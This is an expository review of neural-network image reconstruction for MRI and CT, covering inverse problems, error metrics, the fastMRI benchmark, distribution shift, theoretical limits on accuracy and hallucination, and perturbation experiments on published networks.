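# Reliability of learned image reconstruction under distribution shift, and whether explanation justifies trust

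## Image reconstruction by neural networks, and how it is scored

Image reconstruction is the computation that turns a scanner's raw measurements into a picture a doctor can read. A magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scanner records radio signals that tissue emits in a magnetic field, while a computed tomography (CT) scanner measures X-rays sent through the body from many directions. For decades, reconstruction software followed formulas that engineers wrote by hand. Since about 2016, researchers have trained neural networks to do part or all of the work, mainly so that a scan can record less data. Recording less shortens MRI examinations, which can easily take more than half an hour, and lowers the dose in CT, where every measurement exposes the patient to some radiation. *A Tutorial on MRI Reconstruction* (Çukur, Dar and colleagues, 2025) describes networks that map incomplete data straight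 to an image as having reached commercial deployment.

### Too few measurements

Reconstruction is an inverse problem. In symbols,

y = A(x) + e

where x is the image, y the measurements, e the noise, and A the forward model, the map from an image to the measurements a scanner would record of it. Computing A is easy. Reconstruction has to run it backwards, and Hauptmann and Öktem (2026), in *Learned iterative networks*, name two ways this can go wrong: several images may fit the same data, or a small change in the data may cause a large change in the answer. Mathematicians call a problem with either fault ill-posed.

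An MRI scanner collects its data in k-space, the set of spatial frequencies that make up the image. The centre of k-space holds the broad shapes and the outer parts hold the fine detail. If k-space is complete, an inverse Fourier transform gives the image directly. The scanner fills k-space line by line, and each line takes time, so skipping lines shortens the scan. Fourfold (4x) acceleration means recording about a quarter of them. This leaves fewer measurements than unknowns, and Zbontar, Knoll and colleagues (2018) point out in *fastMRI* that infinitely many images can produce the same measurements.

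A two-pixel image shows why. Its k-space consists of two numbers, the sum of the pixels and their difference. Suppose the scanner records only the sum, which is 10. The image could be (5, 5), (9, 1) or (1, 9), and the sum alone cannot determine which. Adding 4 to one pixel and subtracting 4 from the other leaves the sum unchanged. Changes like this, which do not affect the measurements, make up the null space of the forward model. All three images also pass the data consistency test, which requires that the reconstructed image would produce the actual measurements, within the noise level.

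Real scanners reduce the problem by recording with several receiver coils at once. Each coil is most sensitive to the tissue nearest to it, so each supplies a different set of equations about the same image. Fifteen coils would in theory allow a fifteenfold speed-up, but their sensitive regions overlap and the noise grows, and Zbontar and colleagues put the usual clinical limit at two- to threefold. Beyond that limit, choosing among the candidate images requires information from outside the data, usually called a prior.

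In CT, missing measurements and noise can arise separately. Sparse-view CT takes X-ray projections from fewer directions, which leaves gaps much like the skipped lines of k-space. Low-dose CT keeps the directions but weakens the beam, so the noise e grows and many images fit the measurements to within that noise. The forward model A may also be slightly wrong. In *Deep Learning for Accelerated and Robust MRI Reconstruction*, Heckel, Jacob and colleagues (2024) give patient motion and an uneven magnetic field as cases where engineers know A only partly.

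### From zero-filling to diffusion models

The crudest reconstruction method is zero-filling. Software writes a zero wherever k-space has a gap, applies the inverse Fourier transform and takes the absolute value at each pixel. This uses only the physics of the measurement and involves no learning. The gaps cause aliasing, which appears as ghost copies of the anatomy or a noise-like smear, depending on which lines the scanner skipped. For the two-pixel picture, zero-filling sets the missing difference to 0 and returns (5, 5).

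Total variation (TV) adds a hand-written preference. The software searches for the image x that minimises

½ ‖A(x) − y‖² + λ · TV(x), with TV(x) = Σ √( |x(i+1, j) − x(i, j)|² + |x(i, j+1) − x(i, j)|² )

The first term penalises disagreement with the measurements. The second adds up the sizes of the differences between neighbouring pixels, so it is much larger for a speckled image than for one made of even patches. The physics of the measurement determines A, and only the weight λ is tuned on example scans. TV removes aliasing, but it tends to remove fine detail too.

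A network can instead start from the zero-filled image and clean it up. Zbontar and colleagues did this with a U-Net, a convolutional network that shrinks an image in stages and then enlarges it again. They trained it to minimize the mean absolute error between its outputs and images from complete scans. Their largest version had 214 million weights. This method uses physics only to make the zero-filled image. The network has to learn from examples what aliasing and knees look like, and no later step compares its output with the measurements. This omission can matter a good deal. In *MosaicMRI*, Arguello, Tinaz and colleagues (2026) tested a recent image-to-image generator trained without a data-consistency objective. Its images had excellent visual quality but did not match the measurements, and their pixel error was about as bad as a classical method's.

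Unrolled networks put the comparison back. The designer takes an iterative algorithm, such as one that solves the TV problem, fixes the number of rounds, and replaces the hand-written preference in each round with a small network. In the E2E-VarNet, which Sriram, Zbontar and colleagues (2020), in *End-to-End Variational Networks for Accelerated MRI Reconstruction*, introduced, each of twelve rounds computes

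kₜ₊₁ = kₜ − ηₜ M(kₜ − y) + Gₜ(kₜ)

Here kₜ is the current estimate of the full k-space, ηₜ is a step size, and M is a mask that keeps the recorded positions and sets the rest to zero. Gₜ converts the estimate to an image, passes it through a U-Net and converts the result back to k-space. The mask and the Fourier transform come from physics, while the step sizes, the U-Nets and, in this design, the coil sensitivity maps come from training. The model has about 30 million weights in all.

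At a position that the scanner skipped, M is zero and the middle term vanishes, so whatever appears there comes from Gₜ. At a recorded position, Gₜ still adds its own correction. The twelve repetitions therefore pull the reconstruction toward the recorded data but don't guarantee that it matches them.

A diffusion model used as a prior keeps the learned part and the physical part separate until the scan arrives. Training needs only finished images. Developers add varying amounts of noise to them and train a network to estimate the added noise. The trained network can then turn pure noise, step by step, into a plausible new image. To reconstruct a scan, the software corrects the image between these steps. It computes the measurements that the current image would produce, compares them with the real ones, and adjusts the image to reduce the difference. Song, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *Solving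 Inverse Problems in Medical Imaging with Score-Based Generative Models*, used the method for both CT and MRI. A single CT model handled both sparse-view scans and the removal of metal-implant artefacts, since only A had to change. Because each run starts from different noise, runs can produce different images. Chand, Murtaza and colleagues (2026), in *Cascaded Posterior Sampling With Diffusion Priors for Highly Accelerated MRI*, average five runs into one image and use the samples to map the uncertainty.

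These learned methods give different answers for the two-pixel picture. Suppose nine in ten training patients have the image (9, 1) and the tenth has (1, 9). A network that minimises squared error will return the average, (8.2, 1.8), which matches no patient. An ideal diffusion model will return (9, 1) in nine runs out of ten and (1, 9) in the other. All three answers have the recorded sum of 10.

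Heckel and colleagues also describe plug-and-play methods, which use a ready-made denoiser inside an iterative algorithm, and untrained networks, which are fitted from scratch to the single scan being reconstructed.

### Error scores

With a complete scan as reference, one can measure how far a reconstruction is from it. For a reconstruction x̂ and a reference x with n pixels, the mean squared error is

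MSE = (1/n) Σ (x̂ᵢ − xᵢ)²

and the peak signal-to-noise ratio, in decibels, is

PSNR = 10 log₁₀( max(x)² / MSE )

Higher PSNR is better, and each 10 dB increase means the squared error is ten times smaller. The normalised mean squared error (NMSE) divides the summed squared error by the summed squares of the reference.

In an image of 100 by 100 pixels whose brightest value is 1, an error of 0.01 in every pixel gives an MSE of 0.0001 and a PSNR of 40 dB. Nobody would notice this error. The PSNR is also 40 dB if the reconstruction erases a lesion of two by two pixels, with an error of 0.5 in each, and gets every other pixel exactly right. The squared errors then add up to 4 × 0.25 = 1, and dividing by the 10,000 pixels gives the same MSE of 0.0001.

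The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small patches instead of single pixels. For patches u and v,

SSIM = (2μᵤμᵥ + c₁)(2σᵤᵥ + c₂) / ( (μᵤ² + μᵥ² + c₁)(σᵤ² + σᵥ² + c₂) )

where μ is a patch's mean brightness, σ² its variance and σᵤᵥ the covariance of the two, while c₁ and c₂ are small constants that prevent division by nearly zero. Identical patches score 1. Software slides a window across the image, seven pixels square in the fastMRI work, and averages the results. That average does not rescue the lesion. Of the 8,836 window positions in the example only 64 touch the spot, so even if SSIM fell to zero in all of them the image would still score 0.993.

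The metrics also disagree. When Zbontar and colleagues varied λ for TV, the best NMSE and PSNR generally came with heavier smoothing than the best SSIM. None of the metrics gives extra weight to the places where disease tends to be. Heckel and colleagues observe that most knee abnormalities are likely to lie in small regions of cartilage, meniscus and ligament, while many of the pixels show bone and muscle. According to their review, many of the top models in the second fastMRI challenge produced hallucinations, realistic-looking content that does not match the object, and SSIM did not capture them. Some turned abnormal structures into seemingly normal ones. Removing something real also counts as a hallucination, and it may be harder to notice than added content because nothing in the picture looks out of place.

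### Training, validation and test data

The fastMRI dataset, from New York University and Facebook, set the pattern for how researchers use these scores. It contains raw k-space data from 1,594 knee scans and, since 2019, 6,970 brain scans. All the scans are complete, so each has a reference image. The team randomly assigned the knee scans to a training set of 973, a validation set of 199, and smaller sets for testing and later competitions; the multi-coil test set has 118. Developers fit the weights on the training scans and use the validation scans to choose among versions, for instance to pick λ or decide when to stop training. The test scans are only for the final comparison, and the team withheld their reference images so that no one could tune to them. Researchers upload their reconstructions, and a public leaderboard shows the scores.

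In this protocol, software simulates a fast scan by deleting lines from a complete one. It always keeps a central band (8% of all lines at 4x acceleration, 4% at 8x) and chooses the other lines to keep at random for knees and at regular intervals for brains. Zbontar and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out physical effects, such as stray currents in the scanner, that can depend on the sampling pattern.

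These are the average scores on the multi-coil knee test data, from Zbontar and colleagues for the first two methods and from Sriram and colleagues for the third:

| Method | Acceleration | NMSE | PSNR (dB) | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 4x | 0.0503 | 30.88 | 0.628 |
| U-Net | 4x | 0.0106 | 35.91 | 0.904 |
| E2E-VarNet | 4x | 0.005 | 40 | 0.930 |
| Total variation | 8x | 0.0760 | 28.25 | 0.593 |
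| U-Net | 8x | 0.0171 | 33.57 | 0.858 |
| E2E-VarNet | 8x | 0.009 | 37 | 0.890 |

The gap between TV and the networks is large by any of the three measures, but the gaps between the top networks are small. The next four leaderboard entries that Sriram and colleagues list came within 0.002 of the E2E-VarNet's SSIM at 4x, and the E2E-VarNet was trained to optimize SSIM. Scores also vary between scans, which averages don't show. In the newer MosaicMRI benchmark, which covers joints and spine and keeps all of a patient's scans in the same data split, the E2E-VarNet beats a U-Net by 1.1 dB at 8x, while the standard deviation across scans is about 4 dB for both.

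The protocol depends on raw data. Many public collections hold only finished images, and researchers sometimes compute artificial k-space from them. Heckel and colleagues warn that the processing already applied to these images makes reconstruction easier and the scores too good, and that the metrics cannot detect this bias because the reference image has gone through the same processing.

### How a new case can differ

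Random assignment makes the test scans resemble the training scans, but the scans a network is used on in a hospital may not. Distribution shift is a difference between the cases a network was trained and tested on and those it is used on. In reconstruction, it takes at least six forms.

The anatomy may change, from knees to brains or from adults to children. The contrast may change, because one scanner can weight the same tissue in many ways. For example, the fastMRI knee scans come with and without suppression of the bright signal from fat, and those with suppression are noisier. The scanner may also change, in maker, model or field strength. Most of the public raw MRI datasets that Arguello and colleagues tabulate come from a single manufacturer, Siemens. The fastMRI machines have fields of 1.5 or 3 tesla, whereas MosaicMRI includes a small set recorded at 0.55 tesla.

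The sampling pattern may also change, either in how many lines the scanner skips or in which ones. At the same 15-fold acceleration, Chand and colleagues averaged 32.5 dB when the gaps ran along two directions of k-space and 28.1 dB when they ran along one, though on only ten test slices. Diffusion priors can accept any sampling pattern without retraining, and Heckel and colleagues say that they also generalise easily to new anatomies. The separation of prior from physics explains why these priors can accept any pattern. It does not obviously explain why they would generalise to new anatomies, since the look of the anatomy is what the prior has learned.

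The noise level may differ between training and use, as it does when a CT operator lowers the dose. *Learned Primal Dual Splitting for Self-Supervised Noise-Adaptive MRI Reconstruction* (2025) treats this mismatch as a potential weakness of the E2E-VarNet. The patient may also have a disease that the training scans did not contain. A condition that affects one scan in a thousand would appear about once among the 973 training knees, and there is an 89% chance that none of the 118 test knees would have it.

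In practice, these forms of shift occur together. The 0.55-tesla scans in MosaicMRI, for example, come from a different scanner model as well as a weaker field, and a weaker field usually means more noise. Experiments are needed to measure how far performance falls under each form of shift, and working out what can be concluded from a test score about any of them also requires theory.

### Explanation and trust

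A black box is a system with observable inputs and outputs but no usable explanation of how the inputs produce the outputs. The term fits some parts of a reconstruction network better than others. In the E2E-VarNet, anyone can read the update formula and see what the mask does. *Learned Primal Dual Splitting for Self-Supervised Noise-Adaptive MRI Reconstruction* calls the network's U-Nets black boxes.

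Explaining a network could mean either of two things. A functional explanation describes which outputs the network gives for which inputs, for example with a formula that matches it. The 30 million weights already define such a formula, but no one can understand it, so the interesting case is a much shorter formula that still matches. A mechanistic explanation describes how the network's internal parts produce its output, such as which parts suppress aliasing and which fill in the texture of cartilage. One kind of explanation can exist without the other.

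Çukur and colleagues list the "black-box nature" of purely data-driven networks among the regulatory difficulties these networks face, and credit unrolled networks with "higher user trust". User trust is an attitude, and users may rely on a network that performs badly or reject one that works. Justified trust is reliance backed by good evidence that the system will perform well for the particular patient, scanner and settings.

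The first question is what a hospital can infer from a good average score on a fixed test set about how the network will perform on new patients, other scanners and other settings. The second is whether an explanation of what the network computes could justify trusting it when the score is not enough evidence.

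## What theory says about test sets and missing measurements

### What a test score guarantees

Suppose a developer tests a finished network on n scans and gives each result a loss between 0 (perfect) and 1 (worthless). One minus SSIM will do, with any negative SSIM counted as 0. The average over the test scans estimates the true mean loss, the average over every scan that the same source could ever supply. If the n cases are independent draws from that source, and nobody used them to build or choose the network, Hoeffding's inequality limits how far apart the two averages can be:

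P( |test mean − true mean| ≥ t ) ≤ 2 exp(−2nt²)

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 gives t = √(ln 40 / 2n), which is about 0.043 for n = 1,000. If a network's mean loss on 1,000 independent patients is 0.10, its true mean loss is between 0.057 and 0.143, with 95% confidence. The formula doesn't depend on the network's size or design.

For the 118 scans in fastMRI's multi-coil knee test set, the margin is 0.125, about sixty times the 0.002 difference in SSIM that separated the leading entries. This comparison somewhat overstates the uncertainty in the ranking, because Hoeffding's inequality allows for the most scattered losses possible. Two networks tested on the same scans also tend to do badly on the same ones, so the difference between their scores varies much less than either score. But if 100 teams enter and the organisers announce the best score, the inequality has to hold for all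 100 networks at once, which widens the margin for 1,000 patients from 0.043 to 0.064.

An MRI scan is a stack of slices, and slices from the same patient can be correlated, so they should not be counted as independent cases. For example, a test set might have 1,000 slices from 25 patients, 40 from each. If the losses of two slices from the same patient have correlation ρ, the average loss is only as precise as an average over 1,000 / (1 + 39ρ) independent slices. That is about 49 slices at ρ = 0.5 and 25 at ρ = 1, where Hoeffding's margin is 0.27. The safe procedure is to average the losses within each patient first and let n be the number of patients.

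The guarantee also covers only the distribution that supplied the test cases. Goldman and Tsotsos (2024), in *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction*, argue that image datasets are almost never random samples of the images a model will meet. They allow an exception for a collection of every X-ray one hospital takes in a year, which can serve as a random sample of that hospital's X-rays alone if they change little from year to year. Similarly, when the test cases are fastMRI scans, the inequality applies only to scans like those New York University collected.

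Goldman and Tsotsos conclude that withheld test sets have little statistical foundation, and recommend that evaluators examine a model's decision-making process instead. Their conclusion seems too strong, because a test set that is not a random sample may still give a roughly correct estimate of performance. But that estimate has no margin of error, and collecting more images from the same place does not provide one.

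If the new patients come from a different distribution, a distance between the two distributions limits the damage. The total variation distance TV(P, Q) is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to any one event. For a loss between 0 and 1,

mean loss under Q ≤ mean loss under P + TV(P, Q)

The mean loss can rise only through cases that are more likely under Q than under P. Their extra probability adds up to TV(P, Q), and the loss in each case is at most 1. Suppose a hospital starts to scan patients with a kind of implant that no training patient had, and they make up 10% of its patients while the other 90% are as before. TV(P, Q) is then 0.1, so the mean loss can rise by at most 0.1. It rises by that much if the network had zero loss before and now has a loss of 1 on every patient with the implant.

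A new scanner is a harder case. It may give every image a slightly different noise texture, so that hardly any image is about equally likely under both distributions. The total variation distance is then close to 1, and the inequality allows any mean loss. The network may still reconstruct these images perfectly well, but the distance doesn't depend on what the network does. The bound therefore holds but is uninformative for many realistic shifts.

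Even without a shift, a good mean loss can hide complete failures on a few patients. Suppose one network has a loss of 0.03 on every patient, and another has a loss of 0.01 on 98% of patients and 1 on the remaining 2%. The second network has the lower mean loss, 0.0298 compared with 0.03, even though it fails completely on one patient in fifty. A test on 1,000 patients would include about 20 of these failures, and anyone who looked at the individual scores would notice them. A test on 118 patients has a 9% chance of including none.

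Ruling out rare failures takes very large tests. If there are no failures in 1,000 independent patients, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3% at 95% confidence. Goldman and Tsotsos cite an industrial safety standard whose strictest level for occasionally used parts allows one failure in 10,000 uses. Demonstrating that rate would take about 30,000 independent patients with no failures.

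### A perfect score and a missing pixel

None of this depends on how the scanner works. The missing measurements add a problem of their own, and the two-pixel picture is enough to show it. Let the pixel values lie between 0 and 1, and let the scanner record only their sum y. All the training images have equal pixels, such as (0.2, 0.2) or (0.7, 0.7). The network learns to output half the sum twice:

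Ψ(y) = (y/2, y/2)

The network's test error is zero on a test set of any size, as long as the test images come from the same source. Suppose a patient's image is (1, 0), a bright spot. The scanner records 1, and the network returns (0.5, 0.5), an even grey. The error is √(0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.71, but data consistency is perfect because the two output pixels add up to 1.

The statistical bounds still hold, because the total variation distance between images with equal pixels and images without them is 1. The shift may not be visible in a hospital's raw data, however. Suppose every patient (v, v) is replaced by one with the same sum and as much of it as possible in the first pixel, so that (0.3, 0.3) becomes (0.6, 0) and (0.7, 0.7) becomes (1, 0.4). The recorded sums have exactly the same distribution as before, so no monitoring of the scanner's output could reveal the change. If v is spread evenly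 between 0 and 1, the network's mean error rises from 0 to 0.35.

Machine learning is not to blame for the grey image. Zero-filling and total variation would return it too.

### Kernel size

Could some other method do better on the new patient? That depends on which other patients might turn up. Call the set of images that could occur the plausible images. Gottschling, Campodonico and colleagues (2023), in *On the Existence of Optimal Set-Valued Decoders and Their Accuracy Bounds*, define the worst-case kernel size ("kernel" is another word for null space) as the largest distance between two plausible images that could have produced the same measurement:

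kernel size = sup ‖x − x′‖ over plausible x, x′ with A(x) + e = A(x′) + e′ for some allowed noise e, e′

Half the kernel size is a lower bound on the worst-case error of every method, however it works. If two plausible images x and x′ produce the same measurement, a method returns the same image z for both, because it receives only the measurement. By the triangle inequality, the two errors ‖x − z‖ and ‖x′ − z‖ add up to at least ‖x − x′‖, so one of them must be at least half of ‖x − x′‖.

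If only images with equal pixels are plausible, the sum determines the image and the kernel size is 0. If all pixel pairs in the unit square are plausible, (1, 0) and (0, 1) have the same sum and lie √2 ≈ 1.41 apart, the largest distance between any two pairs with the same sum. Every method then has a worst-case error of at least half that distance, or about 0.71. The network's worst-case error equals this minimum, so neither a larger network nor more training images could reduce it. Reducing it would require another measurement or a good reason to exclude some of the pixel pairs.

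Gottschling and colleagues also prove that the best possible worst-case error is never larger than the full kernel size, and they identify a method that achieves this error. It returns the centre of the feasible set, which consists of all plausible images that could have produced the given measurement. The centre is the point whose greatest distance to any member of the set is smallest, and it may itself be an implausible image. If (1, 0) and (0, 1) were the only plausible images, the best answer to a measured sum of 1 would still be (0.5, 0.5). A method that had to return a plausible image would choose one of the two and be off by 1.41 if the other were the true image.

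Noise increases the kernel size. In the earlier example with equal pixels, if the noise can be anything up to 0.1 in either direction, the images (0.5, 0.5) and (0.6, 0.6), whose sums are 1 and 1.2, can both produce a reading of 1.1. The kernel size is now 0.14 instead of 0. This is still a good situation because the ambiguity shrinks with the noise, which happens whenever a constant D exists such that ‖x − x′‖ ≤ D ‖A(x − x′)‖ for all plausible x and x′. Here D is 0.71. Compressed sensing, the theory behind total variation and related methods, relies on conditions of this type, which can hold if the plausible images are simple enough to describe with a few numbers and the scanner samples them suitably.

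The average kernel size is the mean distance between two images drawn independently from those that share a measurement. Gottschling and colleagues show that the best possible mean error is at least half this distance and at most the full distance. *Average Kernel Sizes* (2025) derives such bounds for finite datasets and gives an example that attains the lower bound. For two-pixel images spread evenly over the unit square, the average kernel size is 0.31 and the network's mean error is 0.24.

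But averages over images have the same weakness as averages over patients. Suppose every patient's sum is 1, and that 98% of them have the image (0.5, 0.5) and 2% have (1, 0). The lower bound on the mean error, half the average kernel size, is then about 0.014. The network's mean error is also about 0.014, nearly as low as the bound allows, yet the network erases the bright pixel in every patient who has one.

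### Accuracy against stability

The two images have so far had identical measurements, but in practice the measurements may differ slightly. If the scanner instead records x₁ + 0.99x₂, the image (1, 0) gives 1 and (0, 1) gives 0.99, so a method could in principle tell them apart. But a network that returns both correctly must change its output by 1.41 when its input changes by 0.01. Noise of 0.01 is therefore enough to make it return one patient's image for the other.

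Gottschling, Antun and colleagues (2020), in *The troublesome kernel*, prove the general form. Let a continuous method reconstruct x and x′ with errors below η, and let the noise-free measurements of x and x′ differ by at most η. Then, near the measurement of x,

largest (change in output / change in input) ≥ (‖x − x′‖ − 2η) / η

With η = 0.01, the right-hand side is 139 in the example. As η shrinks, the ratio grows without limit, so a more accurate method is less stable. The same inequality applies to a method that gets x right but returns something far from x for the nearly identical data of x′. Training with added noise makes a network more stable but less accurate. Evangelista, Loli Piccolomini and colleagues analyse the trade-off in *To Be or Not to Be Stable, That Is the Question* for linear problems that are not underdetermined. In these problems the null space plays no part, and the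 trade-off arises because some changes in the image barely affect the measurements.

It would be a mistake to conclude that a stable method is safe. The two-pixel network is very stable (its output changes by 0.71 times the change in the sum) and it still erases the bright pixel. Another theorem of Gottschling and colleagues covers this case. Let d be a detail whose measurements are tiny, with ‖Ad‖ ≤ δ, and let the method reconstruct the image x + d with an error of at most δ. If the output never changes by more than L times the change in the input, then for all noise e of size up to δ

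‖Ψ(Ax + e) − (x + d)‖ ≤ (1 + 2L)δ

So the method puts the detail d into the image of a patient who doesn't have it. This follows because the data of x and x + d differ by at most 2δ, so the outputs differ by at most 2Lδ, and the error on x + d adds another δ. In the two-pixel example, x is (1, 0) and d is (−0.5, 0.5), the change that flattens the image.

To illustrate the theorem, Gottschling and colleagues trained a network to reconstruct a brain image from a fifth of its k-space. They had added two details to the image, a Mickey Mouse figure built to lie in the null space and a thumb that showed up clearly in the measurements. When given measurements of the brain without either detail, the network added the mouse but not the thumb. The mouse is artificial, but the null space can contain many other details. A 256 × 256 image has 65,536 unknowns, and at 4x acceleration the null space has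 49,152 dimensions.

Another theorem shows that a network can have excellent training and test scores yet fail on nearly all other patients. It concerns a network with a small error on every image in some finite collection, which may contain both the training and test images. Adding a barely measurable detail to one of these images hardly changes the data, so a stable network returns more or less the original image, without the detail. Suppose the plausible images are the collection plus many images altered in this way, and at most a fraction q of new patients have images from the collection itself. The network then gets the detail wrong with probability at least 1 − q, and q can be close to zero.

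The theorem establishes that there are infinitely many such sets of plausible images. It does not establish whether images of human anatomy form such a set, which is what a hospital needs to know. Gottschling and colleagues also prove that someone who knew the set of plausible images could compute networks that avoid the hallucinations. But their algorithm recovers the missing detail from its exact, noise-free trace in the data, and that trace may be so small that a little noise would spoil the answer.

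Training can even lead a network away from the best method. Suppose again that (1, 0) and (0, 1) are the only plausible images, and that only (1, 0) is in the training set. A network with zero training error must reconstruct (1, 0) from a sum of 1, so its error on (0, 1) is 1.41. The worst-case optimal answer, (0.5, 0.5), has a training error of 0.71, so a developer who minimises training error will reject it. Gottschling and colleagues prove a general version of this result and trace it to the training data, whose pairs of measurements and images are not, in general, examples of what an optimal method would do.

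*The Troublesome Kernel*, in its peer-reviewed version in *SIAM Review*, still states in its abstract that hallucinations and instabilities, if they occur, "are not rare events". The theorem behind this claim is weaker. Any harmful perturbation is surrounded by a small ball of others, so random noise that can take any value has a nonzero probability of landing in that ball, but the probability may be negligible. The theorem gives a high probability only for Gaussian noise with a suitably chosen mean, such as the harmful perturbation itself. Scanner noise usually has a mean of zero, so how often it causes hallucinations or instabilities has to be measured.

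Most of these results apply to any reconstruction method, learned or not. Classical methods are exempt if the plausible images are as simple as the method assumes and the sampling suits them, because then two plausible images can have nearly the same data only if they are close together. For example, total variation would be safe if every patient's image were uniform, but so would the network.

### When a false detail is unavoidable

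The transfer theorem gives conditions under which a method must hallucinate. In *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems*, Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues (2026) look for conditions that are necessary as well as sufficient, which requires a definition. Let x be the true image, d a detail that it lacks, and V a set of possible noise values. A method transfers d onto x at size η if

- x + d is itself a plausible image;
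- for every noise value in V, the output lies within η of x + d and at least η away from x;
- for at least one noise value in V, the output is exactly x + d.

For a method that returns several images, such as a diffusion model, distance means the distance to the farthest of them. The threshold for telling the two images apart is η, and d can be much larger than η. In the two-pixel example with noise up to 0.1, the network's output for the patient (1, 0) always lies within 0.071 of (0.5, 0.5) and at least 0.707 from the truth. The flattening of the image therefore counts as a transferred detail for every η between 0.071 and 0.707.

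Their main results concern consistent methods. If the noise is always smaller than ε, a method is consistent when its output always passes the data consistency test with tolerance ε. Such a method can transfer a detail only if the detail changes the noise-free measurements by at most 2ε, with one ε from the noise and one from the test's tolerance. A consistent method therefore cannot add a false lesion if a real one would have clearly changed the measurements.

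Assume also that the method returns only plausible images and that η is at most half the size of d. Then the method transfers d onto x if and only if it is too accurate on x + d. Too accurate means that, among the noise values that make x + d produce the same data as x does with the noise in V, the method reconstructs x + d to within η for all of them and perfectly for at least one that stays below ε. Because x and x + d can produce the same data under different noise, the method returns the same image for both, and an image that is accurate for x + d is wrong for x. For the same reason, the network that reconstructs (0.5, 0.5) perfectly fails on (1, 0). One can therefore test for transfer without knowing the true image, provided one knows that the image without the detail would be plausible.

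The same assumptions limit the size of a false detail d. The true image x is in the feasible set of the data, and so is the returned image x + d, because the method returns only images that are plausible and fit the data. The detail can therefore be no larger than the set's diameter, the greatest distance between two of its members, which is at most the kernel size. The limit differs from scan to scan. In the unit square without noise, a false detail can be as large as 1.41 when the sum is 1, but only 0.28 when the sum is 0.2. Iagaru and colleagues give algorithms that estimate these diameters from a dataset.

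Finally, they prove that some false details are inevitable. They assume that the feasible set of a measurement has a diameter above zero, that η is less than half that diameter, and that the method returns only plausible images. The method will then transfer some detail of size η onto some image in the feasible set if either it is consistent and all its outputs for that measurement lie within η of each other, or it is so stable that no allowed noise moves its output by more than η. A method that returns one image per scan always meets the requirement that outputs lie within η of each other, because it has only one output.

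The argument resembles the one for kernel size. No point can be close to everything in a wide set, so for any output z, the feasible set contains an image x at least half the set's diameter away. If x is the truth, the false detail is z − x. Consistency makes this worse in one respect, because the false image then passes every check against the data. Iagaru and colleagues call these details "small", but that is relative to the feasible set, and when the set is wide the details may not be small to a radiologist. A diffusion model can avoid this conclusion if its samples for one scan differ widely, because the samples then show the ambiguity. The theorem guarantees that some plausible patient would receive a false image, but it does not give the probability that this is the patient in the scanner.

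These results assume a known noise bound and plausible outputs. The lower bounds on worst-case error hold for every method, but the upper limits can fail if a method's output is implausible or doesn't fit the data. For a sum of 1, a method could return the implausible image (3, −2), which fits the data perfectly but is 2.83 away from (1, 0), twice the kernel size. For a sum of 0, a method that ignored the data could return (1, 1), which is plausible but wrong by 1.41, since only (0, 0) is feasible. The upper limits therefore do not automatically apply to the networks in common use. Neither the U-Net nor the E2E-VarNet guarantees that its output is consistent with the data, and Iagaru and colleagues know of no general way to guarantee that an output is plausible.

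The noise bound matters just as much. Gaussian noise has no upper limit, so any bound ε is a choice. A bound that is too small may exclude the true image from the feasible set, while one that is too large makes nearly everything feasible. Iagaru and colleagues showed the effect of noise by training three networks to restore handwritten digits from low-resolution copies, with noise of size 0, 0.3 or 0.6. No two digits in the dataset have exactly the same low-resolution copy, so the kernel size is zero without noise. In that case they saw no hallucinations among 100 reconstructions, even though they had removed every 1, 3 and 4 from the training images. Some digits turned into others with noise of 0.3, and more did with 0.6.

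They write that the relevant noise level is unknown for accelerated MRI. They used a U-Net and the fastMRI brain data at 8x acceleration. To build pairs of images with nearly the same measurements, they replaced the central ventricle, a fluid-filled space in the brain, with one from another patient and kept only the part of the change that lies in the null space. Of 2,000 pairs, 1,686 passed their checks for similar data and consistent reconstructions. The larger of the U-Net's two possible errors was rarely as low as half the distance between the images, but it was of the same order of magnitude. Sometimes it exceeded the full distance, which can happen because two images are only a small part of a feasible set.

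They also pasted in lesions. A pineal cyst still looked real after it was restricted to the null space, and the U-Net's reconstruction did not show it. A mass from another patient changed so much under the same restriction that no data-consistent method could have falsely produced it from those measurements.

These tests used single-coil data computed from finished images. Real scanners record with several coils, so the true ambiguity may be smaller. Iagaru and colleagues also searched the dataset's more than 16,500 brain slices for pairs of real images whose measurements differed so little that noise could explain the difference, and found none. The ambiguity they measured in MRI therefore comes entirely from images they constructed. They judged by eye that the pasted details were realistic and assumed that the ventricle pairs were plausible. Anyone who rejected those judgements would get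 a smaller kernel size.

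## Experiments with small perturbations and inserted details

The theorems do not show how badly the networks that people actually build will fail. In *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction*, Antun, Renna and colleagues (2020) searched for failures directly in six published networks, and their results started a dispute that is still going on. Their software looked for a tiny change in a network's input that would change its output as much as possible. Such a change is usually called an adversarial perturbation, even when no one is attacking the system, as is normally the case with a hospital scanner.

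### Three tests on six networks

Let f be the network and y = Ax the measurements of an image x. The first test looks for a change r to the image such that

‖f(y + Ar) − f(y)‖ is large while ‖r‖ is small

A network is differentiable, so software can compute which small adjustment to r increases the first quantity fastest, make that adjustment, and repeat. Stopping early gives smaller perturbations. For Deep MRI, a network for heart scans, the smallest perturbation was invisible in the image but produced an artefact that a doctor could not easily dismiss as unphysical. The largest perturbation is arguably less dangerous, because it distorted the reconstruction so much that a doctor would reject the result.

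In the second test, Antun and colleagues drew playing-card symbols or the words "CAN U SEE IT" on the image and checked whether the network reproduced them. The drawings stand in for details such as a small tumour. In the third test, they gave the network more measurements than it had trained with. This matters because some Philips MRI scanners let the operator change the acceleration, and therefore the number of measurements, for every scan.

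In the table of results, a dash means that the main article reports none.

| Network | Training data | Tiny perturbations | Drawings | More measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUTOMAP | Brain MRI, 60% of k-space | Severe artefacts | Preserved | Not possible |
| DAGAN | Brain MRI, 20% | – | Blurred | Worse images |
| Deep MRI | Heart MRI, 33% | Severe artefacts | Preserved | Better images |
| MRI-VN | Knee MRI, 15 coils, 15% | Severe artefacts | Partly lost | No improvement |
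| Med 50 | CT of patients, 50 views | Moderate instability | – | Worse images |
| Ell 50 | CT of ellipses, 50 views | – | Erased | Worse images |

Ell 50 has the same architecture as Med 50, but its training images contained only ellipses. Gottschling and colleagues inserted a bird and a logo into an image and gave it to an ellipse-trained network, which washed them out too. The network also distorted the ellipse directly above them, so unfamiliar content can degrade the reconstruction of familiar content nearby.

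Deep MRI and AUTOMAP preserved the inserted drawings, but tiny perturbations ruined their reconstructed images. This fits the trade-off between accuracy and stability, although six networks are too few to establish a pattern.

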